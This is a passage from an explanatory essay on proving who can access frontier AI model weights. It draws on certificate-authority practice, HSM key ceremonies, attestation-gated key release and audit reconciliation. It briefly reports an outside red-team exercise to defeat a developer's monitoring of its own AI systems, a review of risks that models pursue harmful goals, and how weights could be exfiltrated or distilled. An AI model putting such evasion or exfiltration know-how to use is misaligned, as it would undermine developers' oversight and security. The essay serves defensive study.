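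There is no sign that this agent touched any weights. But a CA's list of trusted roles assumes that people do the work, whereas an AI developer's engineers now delegate much of their work to software that can act with their permissions. If an agent can read the weights whenever its user can, authorising forty engineers might also give several thousand agents access. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, although its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee on sensitive machines.

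### "No sign" that anyone accessed the weights

Two other incidents in October 2026 led developers to reassure the public about their weights. An OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room was arrested on 9 October, TechSpot reported that month. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

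OpenAI is probably right about the device, because a recorder in a meeting room picks up speech, not terabytes of data. To judge the wider statement, outsiders would need to know whether the engineer could request access to the weights, which logs OpenAI searched, and whether the engineer could have changed those logs. They can't check any of this. A trial might produce some evidence, but a court hearing a case about a recording device has little reason to examine OpenAI's storage logs.

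The other case involved Anthropic. Researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's report that month, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for reporting flaws, which Cathedral disputed.

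Anthropic's statement is somewhat better supported than OpenAI's because the intruder, Cathedral, has also given its account. Cathedral had no reason to protect Anthropic's reputation, and a startup that had reached the weights of a leading model would surely have mentioned it. But Cathedral's account covers only its own agents. If somebody else had used the same route a month earlier and kept quiet, the public would again depend on Anthropic's logs.

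### What the outside assessors may see and publish

Both companies have recently given outsiders internal access. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced it was giving six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. They also got company computers and workspace. Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

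Anthropic can, however, remove material from an outside report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

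That arrangement is better than a two-page audit opinion in standard wording because readers at least learn where the gaps are. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

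Neither project was an audit of who can copy the weights. An earlier METR review came slightly closer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on the danger that the company's models might pursue harmful goals of their own. The report's contents list shows that this chapter spends less than a page on weight security, as one of several measures for blocking harmful actions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication (it made no redactions). They could judge whether Anthropic's account made sense, but didn't test the controls.

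In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These organisations mostly study how models behave and what happens inside them. Checking lists of permissions is different work, so weight security is probably not the main job of any of them.

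Assessors could do such work if a developer asked. According to the blog post, someone from METR spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI systems. They found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Anthropic's policy also provides for outside reviewers to read a nearly complete risk report and comment on whether the redactions were reasonable. Such a reviewer could at least say whether the six hidden caveats matter. The policy requires this review only when a heavily redacted report covers models that can automate AI research, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. The trust had not requested one by August, according to The Next Web.

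Assessors complicate the headcount too. A complete weight-access claim would have to say whether METR's six people can request the weights.

### Where size helps the defender

A CA couldn't copy these developers' best idea, because it depends on the large size of model weights. A properly random private key for the curve that eMudhra used is 48 bytes, short enough to write on a postcard. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". A two-terabyte model would be about 40 billion times as large as the key.

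Limiting how fast data can leave a building would not protect a key, which fits in a single email. Two terabytes of model weights, however, would take about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits a second and a month at 6 megabits a second, which gives security staff many more chances to notice. Anthropic hopes eventually to set its limits so low that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still struggle to copy the weights out before being noticed. In 2025 it called these controls preliminary.

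The developer can't block all outgoing data, because customers expect answers. Suppose a service sends out 100 million answers a day, averaging four kilobytes each, for a total of 400 gigabytes. A thief who secretly used 1% of this traffic would need 500 days to send the whole model. Storing each number less precisely could perhaps shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, but sending it would still take 125 days.

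Because model weights are so large, copying them out of a developer's network also leaves evidence. DigiNotar's firewall logs couldn't show what the intruder had signed, but if a developer's logs showed a two-terabyte transfer to an unfamiliar address, it would be hard to explain innocently.

These limits don't help against someone who walks out with the weights on a disk, since a two-terabyte disk can fit in a pocket. They also don't help much if a thief redirects a transfer that the developer is making at full speed, for example to open a new data centre. Anthropic tries to prevent this by blocking anyone from saving weights to storage outside its approved locations.

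### Where the comparison with keys breaks down

Most of the other differences favour the thief:

| Signing key | Model weights | Practice that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Can stay inside an HSM while in use | Processors on many machines need readable copies | Keeping the secret in a sealed device |
| A root key signs a few times a year | The model answers questions all day | Witnessing and filming every use |
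| Has a public half that anyone can identify | Has no public half | Matching an audit to the thing in use |
| Browsers can reject it after a theft | A stolen copy keeps working | Distrust and replacement |
| Its signatures don't reveal it | Its answers can train an imitation | Treating access to the secret as the whole danger |

Although model weights are in constant use, the comparison with keys holds up better than it might seem to, because running the model is separate from the dangerous act of making a copy that leaves the developer's control. With a key, signing is both the ordinary act and the dangerous one. A developer couldn't hold a ceremony for every answer, but people should need to copy the weights elsewhere much less often, so the developer could apply some of ICANN's care to those occasions. A CA's everyday issuing key is still a better comparison than the DNS root key, with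 the large difference that the CA's key can do its daily work inside an HSM.

Because weights have no public half, customers also can't tell whether the audited weights produced the answers they get. BDO's report on the Let's Encrypt ceremony gives a fingerprint, which a reader can use to check that browsers use the same key. A developer could publish a hash of its weights, and an auditor could confirm that it matched the files they examined, but customers can't compute that hash from the model's answers.

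A product's name is a poor way to identify model weights. According to the blog post, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only and Fable 5 to the public, but the two have identical weights and differ only in that Fable 5 has broader filters. A claim about "Mythos 5" that left out the servers running Fable 5 could be accurate but useless as protection, because a thief who copied Fable 5's weights could run them without the filters.

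The most serious difference is that nobody can recall stolen weights. This weakens every practice that relies on discovering misuse and then replacing the key or blocking the certificate. A developer that discovers a theft within the hour may catch the thief or warn likely victims, but it can't recall the copy. Tamper-evident bags and public logs can still deter insiders who fear being caught. They do much less to deter a foreign spy who expects to be home before the theft is discovered, so a developer has to rely more on preventing weights from being copied.

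Even with perfect control of the weights, a rival could collect a model's answers and use them to train another model, which engineers call distillation. According to the blog post, Anthropic counts an attempt as successful only if it involves roughly 10,000 or more conversations and makes the rival's model meaningfully better at certain high-risk tasks. At ten kilobytes each, 10,000 conversations total 100 megabytes, too little to trigger a limit designed to stop a two-terabyte copy. Anthropic rewrites some of the model's visible reasoning to make the answers less useful for distillation, though it concedes that this defence is "not yet highly robust". It also expects that closing off such routes will make stealing the weights themselves more attractive.

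## Building a weight-access claim that outsiders can check

Once a developer has encrypted its stored weights, who can read them depends partly on who can get the decryption key. CAs and ICANN have long experience of showing who can get a key.

The machines that run the model still need the weights unencrypted, so the developer also has to control which machines get the key, record each time a machine gets it, and give outsiders a way to check the record.

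### Seven steps, and where they come from

The seven steps in the table combine the practices that still work for weights. No developer seems to have carried out all of them. Steps marked "Inference" follow from what CAs, ICANN or their investigators do, but nobody appears to have proposed them in this form for model weights.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Publish a practice statement for the weights | Existing practice for CAs |
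| 2. Encrypt the stored weights under a key generated before witnesses | The encryption is published advice for AI developers, and the witnessing is existing practice for CAs |
| 3. Require a quorum that includes outsiders to change who can obtain the key | Inference from ICANN's ceremonies |
| 4. Release the key only to machines that prove what software they run | Published proposals and some early products |
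| 5. Commit publicly to the log of key releases | Published proposal for CAs, inference for weights |
| 6. Have an auditor reconcile the log with independent records | Inference from the DigiNotar investigation |
| 7. Report exceptions | Existing practice for CAs |

The practice statement could look like the invented one for Model A, but it should also identify the files by hash. OpenSSF (2025), a group that works on open-source security, has a format that lists every file in a model with its hash and puts one signature over the whole list. An auditor could compare the list with the files in the developer's storage. Large developers will soon need security controls even if they don't publish a statement describing them. According to Nee, in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, an Illinois law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 requires them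 to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access.

RAND already recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit. The second step adds an HSM with a master key, which staff generate in front of an auditor before training starts. Each model's files have their own key, and a key release occurs when the HSM unlocks that key for one machine. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard that expired in October, also proposes an HSM and multi-party key ceremonies. Its root key would sign other keys, which would sign statements about models rather than decrypt weights.

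The HSM releases the key only to software on a list, called the release policy. Anyone who can change the list can add a program that copies the weights to a disk, so changing it should require several people to act together.

Suppose four employees and three outsiders hold approval cards. If any four cards are enough, the employees can change the policy by themselves. If it takes five, every change needs at least one outsider, and the group can still act with two people missing. In general, the quorum has to be larger than the number of insiders. Distrust's *Threat Model*, security guidance for companies that hold cryptocurrency, has a related rule that a quorum of existing keys must approve any new one.

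The outsiders should take their cards home and choose their own PINs. ICANN's officers have no real veto, because staff can drill open the boxes that hold the officers' cards. A real veto is less risky for a developer than for ICANN, because if the outsiders are unreachable, the developer's service keeps running on software they have already approved, and only new software has to wait. A single person should be able to remove a program from the approved list, since a removal might interrupt the service but can't give anybody access to the weights.

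### Releasing the key to an approved machine

The fourth step is attestation-gated key release. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's other software can't read, not even software installed by the machine's owner. The processor can sign an attestation, a statement that identifies the program in the TEE by its measurement. This measurement is a hash of the software the machine loaded at launch.

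NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a guide from the company that makes most AI chips, describes roughly this sequence:

1. The developer chooses the software that will run the model and adds its measurement to the release policy.
2. A machine loads the software in a TEE and asks for the key. The key broker, a program that controls releases, sends back a random number that it will accept only once.
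3. The machine generates a fresh key pair for receiving the reply. Its processor signs an attestation that covers the random number, the measurement and the new public key. The GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic, supplies evidence about itself too.
4. The broker traces the signatures back to the chip makers and compares the measurement with the policy. It refuses if the evidence is old, the firmware is unexpected or someone has turned off a security feature.
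5. The broker encrypts the model's key with the machine's new public key and sends it.
6. The machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering questions.

The random number stops an intruder from reusing an attestation recorded earlier. The fresh public key, which comes from a more specific design by the company OPAQUE, protects against an intruder who passes the broker's random number to an approved machine and sends back that machine's genuine attestation. The broker would then send the intruder a key that only the approved machine could decrypt.

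OPAQUE published its design, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. In *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says the design "protects the model from the customer". A developer could give encrypted weights to a government that insists on using its own data centre, and the government could run the model without being able to copy it.

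Siddique explains the details in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the accepted measurements. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The manifest that the broker applies must be fixed in advance, or an intruder could write a lenient one and sign it with their own keys. Permission also expires, and a machine that doesn't renew it on time must stop serving and wipe its key.

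In Siddique's demonstration, the broker released a key for an approved measurement and refused one for a modified program. The demonstration used synthetic attestations, a placeholder key and no model. OPAQUE's 91 public tests also rely on synthetic certificates, and they skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. All of this is a vendor's account of a product in preview, and the specification has not reached version 1.0.

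If a developer used the manifest on its own machines, it would be both builder and custodian, and its second signature would add little assurance. The cardholders from the third step could sign as custodian instead.

Measurements can also be too coarse. An attestation usually covers what a machine loaded at launch, but data centres often start more programs on the same machine later. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from another vendor, Confidential AI, explains that two different programs on one of the company's machines have the same attestation. Using the attestation alone, the broker could have given either program the other's secrets, so the company had to add a separate way to identify each program.

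### Ryan Hurst's CA in two parts

Ryan Hurst, who objected to vague CPSs, has built a CA on the same principle. *A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises*, published on Unmitigated Risk, describes two programs that run in separate protected environments. The registration authority checks the applicant and applies the CA's rules. The signing oracle is the only program that can use the CA's key, and it repeats whatever checks it can before signing. Someone who breaks into the registration authority can't reach the key from there. An operator who replaces the signing oracle with another program can't sign either, because the new program's measurement isn't on the published list.

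The CA's rules are part of the measured software, so nobody can change a rule without changing the measurement. A CPS has no such link to the system that issues certificates. The signing oracle also makes a fresh attestation for every certificate, because an attestation made at launch doesn't show what the machine is running five hours later. The customer receives these attestations with the certificate, along with proof that the certificate is in a log that independent witnesses have countersigned.

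The system is in preproduction on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Hurst acknowledges that the signing oracle cannot verify an applicant's control of a domain if the registration authority reports it without supplying independent evidence.

A developer could divide its own system the same way, with one program to approve requests for machines and another to release the key. The system would then have the same gap. The second program can verify that a machine runs approved software, but if the first receives a request for 200 more machines in Ohio, no chip can confirm that the developer needs them.

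### What developers have tried

Several AI companies already use this hardware, or plan to, mainly to keep customers' prompts private. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose publicly verifiable policy lists the approved versions of the model and its software. Cohere, a Canadian developer, offers something similar. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish the software that runs its models so that auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers on the idea earlier.

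Miller explains how an outsider can check such a service. The provider publishes its source code and the fingerprint of the finished program, and the outsider compares that fingerprint with the one in the machine's attestation. Public logs keep old attestations, so an auditor can still find out what ran on a given day.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using the same tools to test a secret model. The developer sends the encrypted model to a machine that has attested to its software. The machine runs the tests without revealing the weights, and the attestations go into a public log.

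Outsiders could learn from these projects which software handles a prompt or a test. None seems to include a public count of how often anyone has unlocked the weights, although a developer that already keeps a log of attestations could add one with little extra work.

Protected hardware also doesn't guarantee a well-run service. Miller recounts a campaign in which security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services.

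### Twelve key releases without an approval

Suppose the fictional developer of Model A reports on the first quarter of 2027. Its HSM counts every key release on a counter that nobody can reset. An auditor read 204,118 on the counter at the start of January and 214,600 at the end of March, so the HSM released the key 10,482 times. Staff approve machines in batches, and the approved requests account for 10,470 of the releases, which leaves 12 unaccounted for.

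The auditor starts with the log that the developer committed to publicly. Each entry contains the time, the machine's attestation and the value of the HSM's counter. The log has 10,480 entries, so ten of the 12 releases are in it and two are missing. Like Fox-IT with DigiNotar's leftover serial numbers, the auditor then looks for traces of them in other systems:

| Releases | What the auditor finds | Result |
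|---|---|---|
| 7 | The cloud host's records show machines that crashed while starting and had to request the key again | Explained |
| 3 | Security responders used emergency credentials while the approval system was down, and reported one use after the 24-hour deadline | Exceptions, one of which broke the developer's own rule |
| 2 | On 14 March the counter rose by three between one log entry and the next, while the logging server was restarting | Unresolved |

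The log contains attestations for the first ten, all matching approved software. The auditor can't confirm this for the two missing entries. The host's records show two approved machines restarting in the same few minutes, which may account for the missing entries, but without the attestations nobody can tell which software received the key.

The auditor also checks whether a thief could have used the key. The key is useless without the encrypted weights, and the network's records show no large transfer out of storage that month. But somebody might already have had an old backup. The developer therefore encrypts the weights under a new key and destroys the old encrypted copies it can find. The developer also changes the broker so that it won't release a key until the log has stored the entry. The auditor still reports the two releases as unresolved, because none of these changes shows what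 happened on 14 March.

The developer would publish enough for outsiders to follow the arithmetic:

| Public | Confidential |
|---|---|
| Both counter readings, signed by the HSM | Where the HSM is and who has access to the room |
| The log's signed roots and its number of entries | The entries themselves |
| The figures 10,470, 7, 3 and 2, with an explanation of each | The names of the responders and the addresses of the machines |
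| The hash of the release policy and the date of each change | The full policy, including any software versions with known flaws |

Anyone could subtract 10,480 from 10,482 and see, without the auditor, that two entries were missing. That would be grade-four evidence of a gap in the log. The public would have to rely on the auditor's word for what happened to the other ten.

The developer also shouldn't wait for the quarterly report to disclose the two missing entries. A CA would have 72 hours to disclose a failure like this. The same deadline would work here, if the developer could withhold the details until it had fixed the broker.

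### Leaking the weights without another key

The counter counts only keys, so it would not change if a machine that had decrypted the weights sent them to a hundred other machines. Siddique writes that "An attested application with an approved export function still has that function," so attestation doesn't prevent this copying if the approved software can do it.

The people who approve a program have to read it for ways to export the weights, so it has to be small enough for them to read properly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which ranks this kind of hardware protection fourth on its agenda, also calls for limits on what can enter and leave a protected machine. Separate network equipment should enforce a cap on outgoing data, since an intruder who takes over the approved program could switch off any limit inside it. Even a strict cap only delays theft, and an intruder who stayed unnoticed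 for long enough would still get the weights out. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), another draft internet standard, proposes a layer of enforcement for sensitive information about a model, which can include its weights.

These measures suit the machines that answer customers' questions much better than the ones researchers use. Researchers need to run their own code on the weights, and a policy that lets a machine run any code also lets it run code that copies them. A developer could move some experiments to smaller models and limit how much data other experiments can output, but some work will probably need full access. Its practice statement should therefore say separately how many people can copy the weights from each group of machines. For example, it might report that nobody can copy them from the machines that serve customers, but that 300 researchers can copy them from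 the research cluster. The 300 would matter more.

### Trusting the hardware and its owner

TEEs are much better at keeping out other software than at resisting someone with physical access to the machine. An attacker who extracts a processor's signing key can sign an attestation for any program, and the broker can't detect this because the signature is valid. Pogorelec notes that physical attacks on these chips are well documented and that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

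A developer that owns its data centres has physical access to the machines and plenty of time to tamper with them. It could make an attack harder by registering every chip in advance, so that the broker rejects all others. It could also let an auditor inspect a random sample of chips for signs of tampering. Renting the machines keeps them away from the developer's staff but puts them within reach of the host's technicians. Either way, outsiders also have to trust the chip maker, since it vouches for the keys that sign attestations.

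A more basic problem is that encryption proves nothing about copies that the developer never encrypted. A developer could follow all seven steps and still have an unencrypted copy of the weights on a forgotten server. An auditor can search the developer's storage for files of about the right size, and creating the key before training should mean fewer stray checkpoints. But nobody can prove that no unencrypted copies exist, and a dishonest developer could hide a disk containing one.

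The protection may also be hard to use at full scale. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026) argued that it was practical only for smaller models, because most TEEs protected only the main processor, GPUs were on average 12 times as fast, and data travelled between the two unencrypted. That looks too pessimistic for running a model, given NVIDIA's published procedure for GPUs and OpenAI's tests. Training is more demanding because it links thousands of GPUs for months, and nobody seems to have shown publicly that a frontier developer can do it entirely in protected memory.

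### Secrecy and speed

The published figures would be of little use to a thief. The secret random numbers in the log's hashes hide what each entry contains, and a total of 10,482 doesn't identify anyone a thief could bribe. Rivals are a more realistic worry because they could use hourly counts to estimate how fast the developer was adding machines. To prevent this, the developer could publish only the quarterly total and give the hourly counts to the auditor and a few independent witnesses.

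Whether to publish the source code is a harder choice. If the developer publishes the code that handles the weights, anyone can check it for an export function, but thieves can also search it for bugs. Cohere has decided to publish. A more cautious developer could let the auditor build the program from its source and confirm the measurement, but outsiders would then have to trust that the auditor had read the code well.

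The other practical worry is speed. The broker addresses it by applying the policy automatically, so people vote only on changes to the policy. In the invented quarter, the HSM released the key about once every 12 minutes, far too often for five cardholders to approve each release.

Software updates are more of a problem, because if engineers update the approved program every day, the outsiders will soon sign whatever they are sent. Hurst's two-part CA suggests a way round this. The developer could put the code that handles the weights in a small program that rarely changes, and keep everything else, such as billing and the chat window, outside the TEE. It could also have the cardholders approve a simpler backup version in advance. If engineers then found a dangerous flaw, one person could remove the faulty version and the service could switch to the backup without waiting for new approval.

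The checks needn't slow the computers down much. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes a model's weights once at startup and reuses the hash for every answer. It also saves time by putting many results in a Merkle tree and covering them all with a single hardware attestation.

### Evidence, cost and remaining gaps

The costs here are rough judgements because nobody seems to have published a price for the whole procedure. The four grades are the same as at the start: the holder's word, an auditor's opinion, independent witnesses, and evidence that anyone can check.

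| Practice | Best grade of evidence | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice statement | 1 for its contents, 4 for changes to its wording | Low | The developer may not follow it |
| Encryption under a witnessed key | 3 for the creation of the key | Low for the ceremony, moderate for re-encrypting storage | Copies that nobody encrypted |
| Quorum with outsiders | 3 for changes to the policy | Moderate, mainly in delays to new software | Outsiders may approve code they don't understand |
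| Attestation-gated key release | 2, or 4 if the developer publishes its code and attestations | High, since the developer must redesign how it runs its models | Physical attacks, export functions and research machines |
| Public commitment to the release log | 4 for later changes to the log | Low | Releases that never entered the log |
| Reconciliation by an auditor | 2, or 4 for a mismatch between the log and a signed counter | Moderate | Copies made without a key release |
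| Exception reports | 1, or 2 if the auditor confirms them | Low in money, higher in embarrassment | The developer may keep quiet unless someone can penalise it |
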